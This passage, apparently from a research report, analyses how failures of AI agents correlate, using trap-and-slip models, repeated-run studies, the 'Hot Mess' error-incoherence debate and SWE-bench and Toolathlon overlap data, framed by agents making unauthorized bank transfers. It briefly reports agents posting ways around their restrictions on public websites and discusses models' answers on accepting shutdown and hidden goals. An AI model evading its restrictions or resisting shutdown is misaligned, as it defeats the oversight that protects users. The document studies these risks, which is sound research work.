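| Steps | One agent fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | Outcome correlation |
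|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.49 |
| 50 | 39% | 26% | 16% | 0.44 |
| 100 | 63% | 49% | 40% | 0.38 |
| 200 | 87% | 78% | 75% | 0.27 |

As the task gets longer, the chance that both agents fail rises, because each step brings new chances to go wrong and the agents never recover. Their outcomes nevertheless become less correlated, because one agent's failure becomes weaker evidence that the other failed too. After one step, about half of an agent's failures are due to a trap, so learning that one agent failed raises the other's probability of failure from 1% to 50%. After 100 steps, it raises that probability only from 63% to 77%, since the other agent would probably have failed anyway.

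So a lower correlation doesn't show that the agents are safer. If they never slipped and only traps could make them fail, both would fail 39% of the time and the correlation would be 1. Adding slips lowers the correlation to 0.38, because each agent can now also fail on its own, but raises the rate of joint failure to 49%.

Slips make the agents less likely to make the same mistake. Over 100 steps, both agents fall into the same trap 26% of the time, compared with 39% if they never slipped, because a slip sometimes ends an agent's run before it reaches a trap. In another 23% of cases, both agents fail but at least one of them fails by slipping. The difference between slips and traps matters to the bank if a slip locks an account and a trap leads to an unauthorized transfer.

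If 10,000 agents attempt a 100-step task without a trap, about 3,940 of them fail, each in its own way and at its own time. On the 39% of tasks with a trap, all 10,000 fail. If the trap comes at step 50, about 2,200 agents have already failed by then, and the other 7,800 all fail at that step.

### Agents that undo their mistakes

The assumption that one mistake ruins a run is often too harsh. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's actions, have worked out how much this assumption matters. A program that rarely chooses the wrong action in the situations the expert meets can still make a mistake that puts it in a situation the expert never met, where its training is little help. This problem goes back to *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). If the program's error rate in the expert's situations is ε, it can make as many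 as T²ε mistakes over T steps.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple explanation of why errors can grow with the square of a task's length. The probability that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). A program that never recovers gets that step and every later one wrong, for a total of T − t + 1 wrong steps. With ε = 0.5%, the expected number of wrong steps is about 22 in a 100-step task and 74 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length more than triples the number of wrong steps.

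The growth is much slower if mistakes are reversible. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove that if any single mistake adds the equivalent of at most u wrong steps when the expert takes over afterwards, the program's mistakes add at most uTε in total. If u is three, the limit is 1.5 wrong steps in 100 and 3 in 200. This guarantee holds only if the program's error rate is ε in the situations that its own mistakes lead to, and not just in the expert's. Language models may not meet this condition, since they too learn largely by predicting what people wrote. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models made more errors when their earlier output contained errors, although models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this.

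For a population of agents, it matters which mistakes they can undo. The next table returns to the 100-step task and varies this.

| Assumption | One agent fails | Both fail | Outcome correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents undo nothing | 63% | 49% | 0.38 |
| Each agent undoes 90% of its slips, but no traps | 42% | 40% | 0.88 |
| Each agent undoes 90% of slips and escapes 90% of traps, independently of the other | 10% | 1.3% | 0.05 |

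An agent can often spot a slip because the result looks wrong, but in a trap the wrong action looks right to every agent, so the mistake is harder to spot. If agents learn to correct only their slips, they become more reliable, but their errors become more correlated because most of the remaining mistakes are shared. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in software, where debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse.

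Joint failure falls most when the agents can escape traps, especially if they escape for different reasons. If instead both agents always notice the same 90% of traps and miss the same 10%, they both fail 5.1% of the time, about four times as often as in the last row. Noticing a mistake also doesn't help if the action can't be undone, as when an agent recognizes a forged notice an hour after sending the money.

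### Contact between agents

So far the model has assumed that the agents have no contact. If they read each other's output, one agent's mistake can mislead the rest. In the extreme case, where every agent copies any mistake that another makes, two agents both fail 78% of the 100-step tasks, and ten agents all fail 99.6% of them, because a mistake by any one agent makes them all fail. The agents that used public websites to post ways around their restrictions show that this kind of copying can happen in practice.

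Contact between agents can also protect them. If they reach a trap at different times, the later ones can avoid it if they see the first one fail. Comparing opinions is less useful. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites work by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues in which polling several answers could fail to improve on a single one and could amplify misconceptions the models shared.

### Environments that funnel or scatter

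The example also assumes that agents meet the same traps whichever path they take. This is reasonable where the environment leads them all to the same place. Every agent that moves money may have to use the same transfer form, and every agent that looks for news may find the same false report. In other environments, a small early difference leads agents to situations with little in common, each with its own traps. The 0.5% chance of a trap then works like a second kind of slip. Each agent still fails 63% of the time, but the outcome correlation is zero and both fail 40% of the time, down from 49%.

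Whether scattering makes the bank safer depends on how many failures it can survive. Suppose there are 10,000 agents and every failure is a mistaken withdrawal. In the environment that scatters the agents, the number that fail is almost always about 6,330. In the one that funnels them, there is a 39% chance that all 10,000 fail, and otherwise about 3,940 do. With the funnel, a bank therefore collapses 39% of the time whether it can survive 5,000 withdrawals or 8,000. If the agents scatter, a bank that can survive 8,000 is safe, but one that can survive only 5,000 is almost certain to collapse.

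Divergence can therefore keep a population from failing all at once if it takes agents away from the cause of the failure, but it does not reduce a high failure rate in each agent. Funnels can also help if they lead somewhere safe. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell point out that mistakes do little harm when the expert's actions soon bring the system back to its usual states, whatever happened before. A bank that cancels every unconfirmed transfer at the end of the day would have this effect.

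Most real events probably fall between the two extremes. Reliability engineers have models for such cases. In one, from *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), a shared stress builds up and each component fails once the stress passes its own tolerance. A sudden jump in the stress can break several components at once and leave others working. Similarly, a moderately convincing forgery might fool some agents and not others.

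### What researchers need to measure

The results of these calculations depend on numbers that nobody can work out from first principles. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, also concluded from the software models that engineers have to measure how far failures depend on each other rather than assume it.

The basic quantity is each agent's probability of failure on each task, and estimating it takes many runs of the same task. With too few runs, the estimated correlation can be badly wrong. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 on every task, so the correlation is zero, and a tester runs each task twice. By chance, the observed failure rate will be 0% on a quarter of the tasks, 50% on half and 100% on a quarter. The variance of those rates is 0.125, which gives a correlation of 0.5 in the formula. The tester can avoid this mistake by counting how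 often both runs fail, which happens on 25% of tasks, as expected if the runs are independent.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, 2025) estimated the share of the variation in agents' results that comes from differences between tasks. This share is the correlation in the formula. Their estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs per task on structured tasks, but needed at least 32 on complex ones. The runs must also be independent. Zhao (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026) warns that runs launched together may share infrastructure, so an outage can make a task look hard, and recommends comparing runs from different batches.

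How the risk changes during a task is harder to establish. The trap-and-slip example assumes that the risk is the same at every step, as does Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk falls, while *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that it accelerates. Zhao shows that plotting success against task length cannot show which is correct. The long tasks that agents complete are mostly those with a low risk per step, so the average risk appears to fall with length even if it is constant within every task.

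Running each task twice can help test whether the risk of failure is constant within each task. If it is, two runs of a task of length t face as much total risk as one run of a task of length 2t. The share of tasks of length t on which both runs succeed should then equal the share of tasks of length 2t on which a single run succeeds. If the first share is higher, that would suggest that the risk rises during the task. The test's main assumption is that longer tasks are not also riskier per step.

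Researchers also need to record where each run first went wrong and whether the agent could have recovered, because success rates don't separate traps from slips. *LEAD* (2026) found that models' errors in long puzzles were concentrated on a few hard steps, which hints that traps are common. If different models go wrong at the same steps, their errors are closer to traps than to slips, but the models may still make different errors there.

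The formulas apply to misbehavior as well as to failure. If f is the probability of an unauthorized transfer in a given situation, the formulas give the chance that two agents both make one. But misbehavior may be so rare that joint cases are almost impossible to count. If each of two agents makes an unauthorized transfer in one situation in 10,000, independence predicts one joint case in 100 million situations, and no test is that large. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They found that for software that must almost never fail, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Testers can instead look for situations that make misbehavior more likely and run many agents in each.

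## Repeated runs of one agent

Researchers can measure how much an agent's behavior depends on chance by giving it the same task many times. Two runs of one agent share the same model and harness, along with anything that agents from different developers might share, such as training text and methods. If even these runs behave differently, different agents have no stronger reason to behave alike.

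The formulas for joint failure turn this into a limit. Let r_A be the outcome correlation between two runs of agent A, and r_B the same for agent B. The covariance between the two agents' failure probabilities cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, so

outcome correlation between A and B ≤ √(r_A × r_B).

If r is 0.64 for one agent and 0.25 for the other, the correlation between their outcomes cannot exceed 0.4. This limit applies to any event that either happens in a run or doesn't, such as an unauthorized transfer, provided that runs of the same task are independent. But many agents can misbehave at once even when the correlation is low, as in the earlier example of the false report.

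### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated runs to ask how advanced AI will fail. It might steadily pursue a goal that its developers did not intend, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, split each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average output and the correct output, and variance is how much individual outputs scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

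The measure is easiest to follow on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair faults in real software and small programs called unit tests check the result. Suppose an agent's code fails a particular test in a fraction f of runs. The average squared error is then f, the squared bias is f² and the variance is f(1 − f). Over many tests,

error-incoherence = 1 − (average of f²) / (average of f).

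The average of f² is the probability that two runs both fail a test, and the average of f is the probability that a single run fails. For repeated runs, error-incoherence is therefore the probability that a second run passes a test that the first run failed. In the earlier example, where runs fail with probability 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.1 on the rest, error-incoherence is 1 − 0.41/0.5, or 18%.

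Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. Besides SWE-bench, they used GPQA's science questions, MMLU's general-knowledge questions, and a set of safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. Most tests used at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, the models answered each question three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variation in the answers comes from changes in the prompt.

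In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at their median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Splitting SWE-bench runs by their number of actions gave the same result.

This differs from the trap-and-slip example, where the probability that a second agent succeeds after the first has failed falls from 50% on a one-step task to 23% on a 100-step task. A rise with task length suggests that real agents don't simply make fatal mistakes at a steady rate. For instance, they may recover in some runs and not in others.

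Error-incoherence did not change consistently with model size. In the Qwen3 family, it fell with size on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose slightly on the hardest ones. The Gemma 3 results were similar, but Llama 3 did not show the rise. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance, which means they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

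When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question in groups of up to 32, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. A bank customer could not as easily use averaging with an agent that transfers money, because the money leaves with the first transfer.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, agents would be less likely to share a hidden goal that makes them all misbehave in the same way. But the paper's most direct evidence on misbehavior is weak. The researchers chose to show a question about being disconnected because its variance was among the highest, and Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to it on almost every attempt. The safety questions also measure what a model says about itself rather than what it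 does.

### Disputes over the measure

Error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not how often the model errs. Suppose again that a false report gives every agent a 30% chance of making an unauthorized transfer. The squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, so error-incoherence is 70%. Even with errors this inconsistent, the bank still faces about 3,000 unauthorized transfers from 10,000 agents.

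The blogger RobertM made a related objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, but it could still work against its users. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thought that the results on model size, if anything, suggested that larger models are more coherent.

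In their replies to RobertM, members of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers. They revised their blog post and now call the measure error-incoherence. They stood by the finding on length, which they regard as much more robust than any result on size. They also argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, because it would keep reaching the same unwanted outcome. That is true only if the model has an occasion to pursue the goal during the test. For example, a model that behaves well until a bank run starts would not show this bias on SWE-bench.

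The measure also needs a defined right answer, such as a multiple-choice key or a set of unit tests, so it is of little use for studying open-ended goals. Hägele and colleagues add that their tasks probably contained no serious flaw in what training rewarded. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. This exception matters for shared misbehavior because if several developers reward agents for protecting account balances and forget to penalize unauthorized transfers, their agents could all err in the same direction.

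On multiple-choice questions the measure has a further quirk. The main analysis averages the logarithms of a model's answer probabilities, which gives great weight to answers that the model sometimes rules out. Take a model that is certain of its answer on every attempt, and that always gives the same wrong answer when it is wrong. The definition then gives these values:

| Attempts with the right answer | Error-incoherence |
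|---|---|
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 60% | over 99.9% |

A model can therefore appear far less coherent just because the right answer has become its most common one. The effect is weaker when a model spreads its probability over several options, as Hägele and colleagues allowed the Anthropic and OpenAI models to do. They also report similar patterns with a squared-error measure that avoids the effect. But *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend.

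The finding on length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a short argument may justify only one or two answers to a question, while a long one can justify several. Answers reached by long reasoning would then scatter more because of the question, whichever model answered it. Comparing long and short answers to the same question doesn't rule this out. The cause matters less than the pattern for predicting whether agents will scatter on long tasks, but the pattern might not hold for tasks where all long lines of reasoning lead to the same result.

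Knowing what goes wrong in the inconsistent runs would also help. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes agents that lose track of an early instruction, agents that never look for information they need, and agents that know the facts but weigh them badly. The post offers no data, but it predicts that lost instructions explain most of the inconsistency, and suggests repeating the instruction just before the decision to see whether the error disappears. The distinction is useful for the bank because an agent that never thinks to check the regulator's notice would make the same mistake in every run.

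### Newer models on clear questions

A model's answers can vary between runs because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options, so variation doesn't necessarily mean that the model has no stable position. Graham and colleagues tried to remove both causes by writing 175 short questions that were clear and either important or easy to judge, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, each question 20 times. Another model then sorted the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold at the same time.

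They then calculated the entropy of each set of answers,

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers that take position k. The exponential of H gives an effective number of positions. It is 1 if all 20 answers agree, 1.22 if one differs from the other 19, and 2 if they split evenly. The 16 models averaged about 1.06, and each took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

Models that researchers had deliberately trained on bad behavior were much less consistent. One, trained to write insecure code, averaged about 2.4 positions and gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was. Some of these models had lost mathematical ability, so general damage may explain part of the inconsistency. Adding harmless examples to the training data of two politically biased models restored their consistency. Inconsistent misbehavior in such experiments may therefore result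 from narrow training rather than a general tendency of misaligned models.

These results suggest that copies of one model do not always scatter. When the right position is clear, copies of a current model nearly always take it, and they might also agree on a wrong one. But Graham and colleagues tested models without tools or a harness, so their test did not cover the long chains of action in which Hägele and colleagues found the most scatter.

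### Three runs of every task

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analyzed longer tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. The tasks use everyday and professional software, such as calendars, email, online shops and databases, and take about 20 rounds of tool use on average. Twenty-two models attempted 108 tasks three times each, and Lee had three complete runs for 2,286 combinations of model and task. The table compares the results of these runs with what would happen if every run had the same chance of success.

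| Result of the three runs | Combinations | Share | Share if all runs had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail | 1,485 | 65.0% | 44.5% |
| One succeeds | 267 | 11.7% | 41.4% |
| Two succeed | 248 | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| All succeed | 286 | 12.5% | 1.3% |

Results were mixed in 22.5% of combinations, compared with the 54% expected if every run had the same chance of success. However, some of the combinations with three failures could still succeed on another run, since an agent that fails a task 80% of the time will fail it three times in a row about half the time.

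The run-to-run outcome correlation follows from these counts. Of the 6,858 runs, 5,237 failed, or 76.4%. If someone picks two of the three runs at random, both fail in every combination with no success, in a third of those with one success, and in none of the others. The probability that both fail is therefore (1,485 + 267/3) / 2,286 = 0.6885. Under independence it would be 0.764², or 0.5831, so

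outcome correlation = (0.6885 − 0.5831) / (0.764 × 0.236) = 0.58.

After one run fails, the next run of the same agent on the same task fails 90% of the time, compared with 76% for runs in general. After a success, the next run succeeds 68% of the time, compared with 24% in general.

The figure of 0.58 pools tasks and models, so it partly reflects that some models are better than others at everything. Using Lee's results for each model removes that effect. Two runs drawn from a mixed combination differ two times out of three. If a model succeeds in a share p of its runs and has mixed results on a share m of its tasks, its outcome correlation is 1 − m / [3p(1 − p)]. The next table applies this formula to five of the 22 models.

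| Model | Runs that succeed | Tasks with mixed results | Outcome correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3% | 21.3% | 0.68 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 43.5% | 26.8% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 Thinking | 35.2% | 37.9% | 0.45 |
| o4-mini | 15.1% | 23.1% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5% | 7.6% | 0.25 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest correlation between repeated runs of all 22, and Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest. On these tasks, GPT-5.1's outcomes could correlate at up to 0.66 with those of Claude 4.5 Opus, but only up to about 0.41 with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each figure is rough because there are only 108 tasks. Still, the stronger agents' outcomes can clearly agree substantially despite chance variation between runs, while the weakest agents' outcomes can agree less.

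Other evidence also suggests that consistency varies by model. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models over five runs each on 50 SWE-bench tasks, all in the same simple harness. Claude varied least between runs, followed by GPT-5, Gemini and Llama. The order was the same on a question-answering benchmark.

More recent models still vary between runs on hard tasks. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents try to rebuild electronic circuits by experimenting on their pins. Over two trials per task, GPT-6 Astra passed 5 of 18 tasks both times, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 6. Scores on the same task differed between trials by an average of about 15 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 16 for Claude Opus 5.5. When the agents received guidance about the circuit's function, the differences shrank to 11 and 7 points. Two weaker models, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, had small differences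 only because they scored close to zero every time, so their consistency is not a sign of safety.

### When runs drift apart

Lee also examined how runs of the same model on the same task come to succeed or fail. The analysis relies on what Lee calls a canonical path, which is in practice a set of tools. A tool belongs to the set C for a task if more than half of the successful runs used it. If a run used the set of tools T, its adherence to the path is

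adherence = |T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|,

the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either. A run that uses two of three canonical tools and two others scores 2/5, or 0.4. To avoid judging a model by its own habits, Lee left out all successful runs by models of the same family when defining C.

On 58% of the tasks with enough successes to compare, successful runs used similar tools, with an average overlap above 0.6. In the earlier model's terms, these tasks lead successful agents from different developers along much the same route. This overlap doesn't show whether unsuccessful agents leave that route in the same direction as one another.

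In 488 combinations where some runs succeeded and others failed, the successful runs scored 0.060 higher on adherence. The difference was small and appeared late. In the runs that Lee could track over time, it was −0.002 after the first tenth of the run and 0.012 at the halfway point, neither distinguishable from zero. It was 0.015 at three-quarters and 0.039 by the end. Lee infers that failure comes from gradual drift rather than a single early mistake.

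Drift also made further drift more likely. After a call to a tool outside the canonical set, the chance that the next call was also outside it rose by 22.7 percentage points, compared with a baseline of 18.1%. The estimate comes from 35,045 consecutive pairs of calls and accounts for some runs straying more than others overall. The rise was 24.7 points in runs that failed and 20.7 in runs that succeeded. A small random difference can thus grow as a run continues, and this kind of divergence would keep two agents from repeating each other's actions.

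One of Lee's examples looks less gradual. The model GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone on GitHub, and its successful run took six steps. A failed run made the same first five choices, then fetched a web page instead of writing the required file, and made 32 more calls outside the canonical set. The wrong turn came about a sixth of the way through the failed run. The averages may therefore combine many slow drifts with some early wrong turns.

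The data also do not establish whether straying causes failure. An agent may try unusual tools because it has already hit an unexpected error. Lee acknowledges that some unrecorded feature of a run could cause both straying and failure, and proposes an experiment that restarts some runs partway through. Lee estimates that restarting the one-third of runs with the lowest adherence would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but has not tried it.

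Studies that examine runs in finer detail find that they diverge earlier. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agent configurations ten times on all 500 tasks in a version of SWE-bench. The runs diverged within the first few percent of their text. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) also reports that divergence was concentrated early, in 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. These agents mostly used the same tools in the same order but varied the details they entered. Only differences in the choice and order of tools were related to success.

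These findings are compatible with Lee's, because two runs can differ in wording from the first line and still use the same tools until much later. But which differences are harmless depends on the task. If two agents both open the bank's transfer form but only one enters an amount over the customer's limit, a measure based on tool names would still count their actions as identical.

### When copies fail together

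*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* contains some of the strongest evidence that copies of one model can fail together. Its main experiment covered 18,000 tasks in which one agent passed its work to another, and varied whether the two agents used the same model, different models or models from different companies. When both agents were copies of Mistral Small and at least one failed, both failed 90% of the time. The correlation between their failures (φ) was 0.916, well above that for any model in Toolathlon.

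The handoff probably explains some of the association, since the second copy can inherit the first one's mistake. But the association fell when a different model replaced the second copy, with the handoff still in place. Sharing a model therefore seems to make joint failure more likely than the handoff alone does.

The same paper cites the triage study, *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026), in which the joint error rate was 3.53 times the rate expected if errors were independent. That figure is weaker evidence about language models than it might seem, because none of the study's agents was a language model. The system sorted records of network traffic by how dangerous they were. One agent was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Another compared each record with the most similar past cases, and a third decided between the two or called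 in a human.

The first two agents were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of 82,332 records. Both were wrong on 13.4%, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. They used different methods but learned from the same records and the same 30 features. On hospital records, where a similar system predicted which patients would return, joint errors were only 1.30 times as common as expected under independence, and φ was 0.283.

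The ratio of 3.53 also depends heavily on how often the agents fail. In Toolathlon, the outcome correlation of 0.58 is close to the φ of 0.612 in the network study, yet two runs both fail only 1.18 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Toolathlon agents fail three-quarters of the time, so many joint failures would occur anyway, and a similar correlation produces a much smaller ratio. A large ratio is expected when failures are rare and correlated, as is likely for serious misbehavior.

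McDonnell and colleagues then used a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between categories, in place of the agent that compared past cases. On the network records φ fell from 0.612 to 0.518, but on the hospital records it rose from 0.283 to 0.696, because the new agent tended to fail on the same cases as the random forest. So replacing one agent with a different kind can make joint failure more likely.

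## Different models on the same agent tasks

Repeated runs of one agent set a limit on how strongly two agents' outcomes can correlate. Researchers measure how close different agents come to that limit by comparing which tasks the agents fail. Much of the public data comes from SWE-bench Verified, 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers checked before release.

### Shared successes and failures on SWE-bench

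*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audited the results of 134 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The ten highest-scoring agents all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their results differed on only 164. They solved 77.3% of the tasks on average. If their results had been independent, there would have been only about 38 tasks that all ten solved, and almost certainly none that all ten failed.

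The top two agents solved 396 tasks each:

| | Second agent solves | Second agent fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent solves** | 378 | 18 | 396 |
| **First agent fails** | 18 | 86 | 104 |
| **Total** | 396 | 104 | 500 |

If the two models had failed independently, they would have failed about 22 of the same tasks (104 × 104 / 500) instead of 86. The correlation between their failures (φ) is 0.78, higher than the 0.68 between repeated runs of the most consistent model in Toolathlon, though the two benchmarks have different tasks.

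Liu and colleagues also found that, among the 16 agents that solved at least 370 tasks, the stronger agent in a typical pair solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. If each agent's successes were spread randomly across the tasks, the figure would be 77.4%.

The audit is weaker evidence about models from different developers than these figures suggest. Each leaderboard entry combines a model with a harness, and only 46% of entries name a single identifiable model, so some of the top ten may use the same model. The submissions date from 2023 to 2025, and each agent ran only once.

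The harness also makes a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks depending on which of nine harnesses it ran in, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The scores of the top 30 entries span only 8.8 points. Teams chose their own harnesses, and the range may partly reflect how much work they put into them. Still, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, 2026) found that a different harness can change which tasks a model solves even if its overall score does not improve. Two bank customers' agents could therefore fail in different situations even if they use the same model.

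Faults in the benchmark can also make agents fail together. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function, get_annotation, that the description never mentions. An agent that fixes the problem but gives its function another name fails the tests, so all ten leading agents could fail such a task without making any mistake.

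The 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks, more than the 51 that all ten agents failed. Liu and colleagues argue that flaws in the tasks are not the main explanation, because people who rated the tasks beforehand judged the shared failures to be harder. The raters expected 49% of the shared successes to take an engineer less than 15 minutes, but only 14% of the shared failures. This is good evidence that real difficulty matters, but it doesn't rule out flaws, since a complicated task is also easier to describe badly.

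Agents may also solve the same tasks because they remember the same solutions from training. OpenAI found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the original human fix or details of the task description for some tasks, so the models had seen those tasks in training. Success on such tasks is weak evidence of how agents would handle a new event. At the time, OpenAI encouraged others to switch to the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, but it later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken too.

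### Difficulty, luck and special strengths

Agents can fail the same tasks because those tasks are hard for every model. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) tested how well task difficulty predicted failure in 3,492 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified, all in the same harness. They measured each task's difficulty as the share of 16 other models that failed it.

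Their measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. An uninformative score gives 0.5, and a perfect one gives 1. The difficulty score, which is based on other models' results on the same task, reached 0.92, while programs that checked the first 20 steps of a run for signs of trouble reached only about 0.62. These programs did not measurably improve the predictions once the task's difficulty and the model's identity were known.

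The AUROC of 0.92 mainly measures how well the difficulty score separates hard tasks from easy ones, because 99.66% of the pairs it compares are runs on different tasks. Two runs of the same task have the same score, so the AUROC within a task is 0.5. The 0.92 therefore doesn't show that the score explains almost everything about a failure. The score also counts a task with broken tests as hard.

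Models could still have different strengths that make them fail on different tasks. The best of the seven models solved 76.8% of the tasks, while 86.8% were solved by at least one model. Luck can produce a ten-point gap like this even if the other models can't do anything the best one can't. Suppose that model A solves each task with probability 0.7 and model B, independently, with probability 0.6. At least one of them succeeds on 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88% of tasks, 18 points more than A alone, although A is the better choice for every task. Running A twice would raise the figure to 91%.

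Shi and Assunção tested whether luck could explain the gap by simulating results in which some tasks were harder than others but no model had special strengths. The real gap was no larger than the simulated ones. This does not prove that the models have no special strengths, because they have not yet worked out how large a difference their test could detect.

Repeated runs are needed to tell whether a model is better at a particular task or just got lucky. In a pilot, Shi and Assunção used data on two older Llama models that had each attempted 522 software tasks at least four times. They attributed 53% of the variation in outcomes to the task, 42% to differences between runs of the same model, and 4.6% to one model being better at particular tasks. The weaker model did have some real strengths. When it beat the stronger one on a task in one half of the runs, it did so again in the other half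 44% of the time, compared with 19% expected by chance. But this happened on only about 15 of the 522 tasks.

These shares convert to the outcome correlations used earlier. Two runs of the same model on a task share the task's difficulty and the model's particular strength on that task, so their outcomes correlate at about 0.53 + 0.046 = 0.58. Runs of different models share only the difficulty, which gives a correlation of about 0.53. Changing the model therefore lowered the correlation only slightly, and most of the disagreement between the two models came from variation that each also showed between its own runs.

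The pilot can't show how far this holds for current agents, because both models come from the same family. Other evidence supports the view that task difficulty matters. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory to four coding benchmarks. It gave each task one difficulty and each agent an ability equal to the sum of a model part and a harness part. On the two benchmarks where it could be tested, this method predicted the results of new combinations of model and harness better than each task's average success rate did.

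### How the choice of tasks changes the overlap

A newer benchmark seems to show much less agreement. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 61 programming tasks in which a simulated user adds requirements and reports faults as the work goes on. All the models used the same harness. GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4 each completed 43 tasks. On tasks that at least one of the 12 models completed, the median overlap in failures between pairs of these models was 20%.

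The overlap is the number of tasks that both models fail divided by the number that at least one of them fails. Each of the four models failed 18 tasks, including nine that none of the 12 models completed. The 20% counts only tasks that some model completed, so it leaves out half of each model's failures, which has a large effect on the result. The next table shows the recalculated result for a typical pair.

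| Tasks included | Number of tasks | Failed by each model | Failed by both | Overlap | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61 | 18 | 12 | 50% | 0.53 |
| Completed by at least one model | 52 | 9 | 3 | 20% | 0.19 |
| Completed by some models but not all | 38 | 9 | 3 | 20% | 0.13 |

The same two models thus have a φ of 0.53 or 0.13, depending on which tasks are counted. Removing the tasks that no model completed removes every unanimous failure, so it is bound to make the models look more independent. This would happen even with 12 copies of one model. If each copy failed hard tasks 90% of the time, at least one would probably complete a given hard task by luck, which would keep that task in the sample. All 12 would fail some other tasks, and those would be removed even though they were no harder.

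Excluding those tasks makes sense for a customer who wants a second agent as a backup, since no choice of backup would have helped with them. The bank needs to include them because it has the most to fear from events that every agent fails to handle. But some of the tasks may be impossible for any agent for reasons that wouldn't arise at a bank, so the higher figure isn't necessarily right either.

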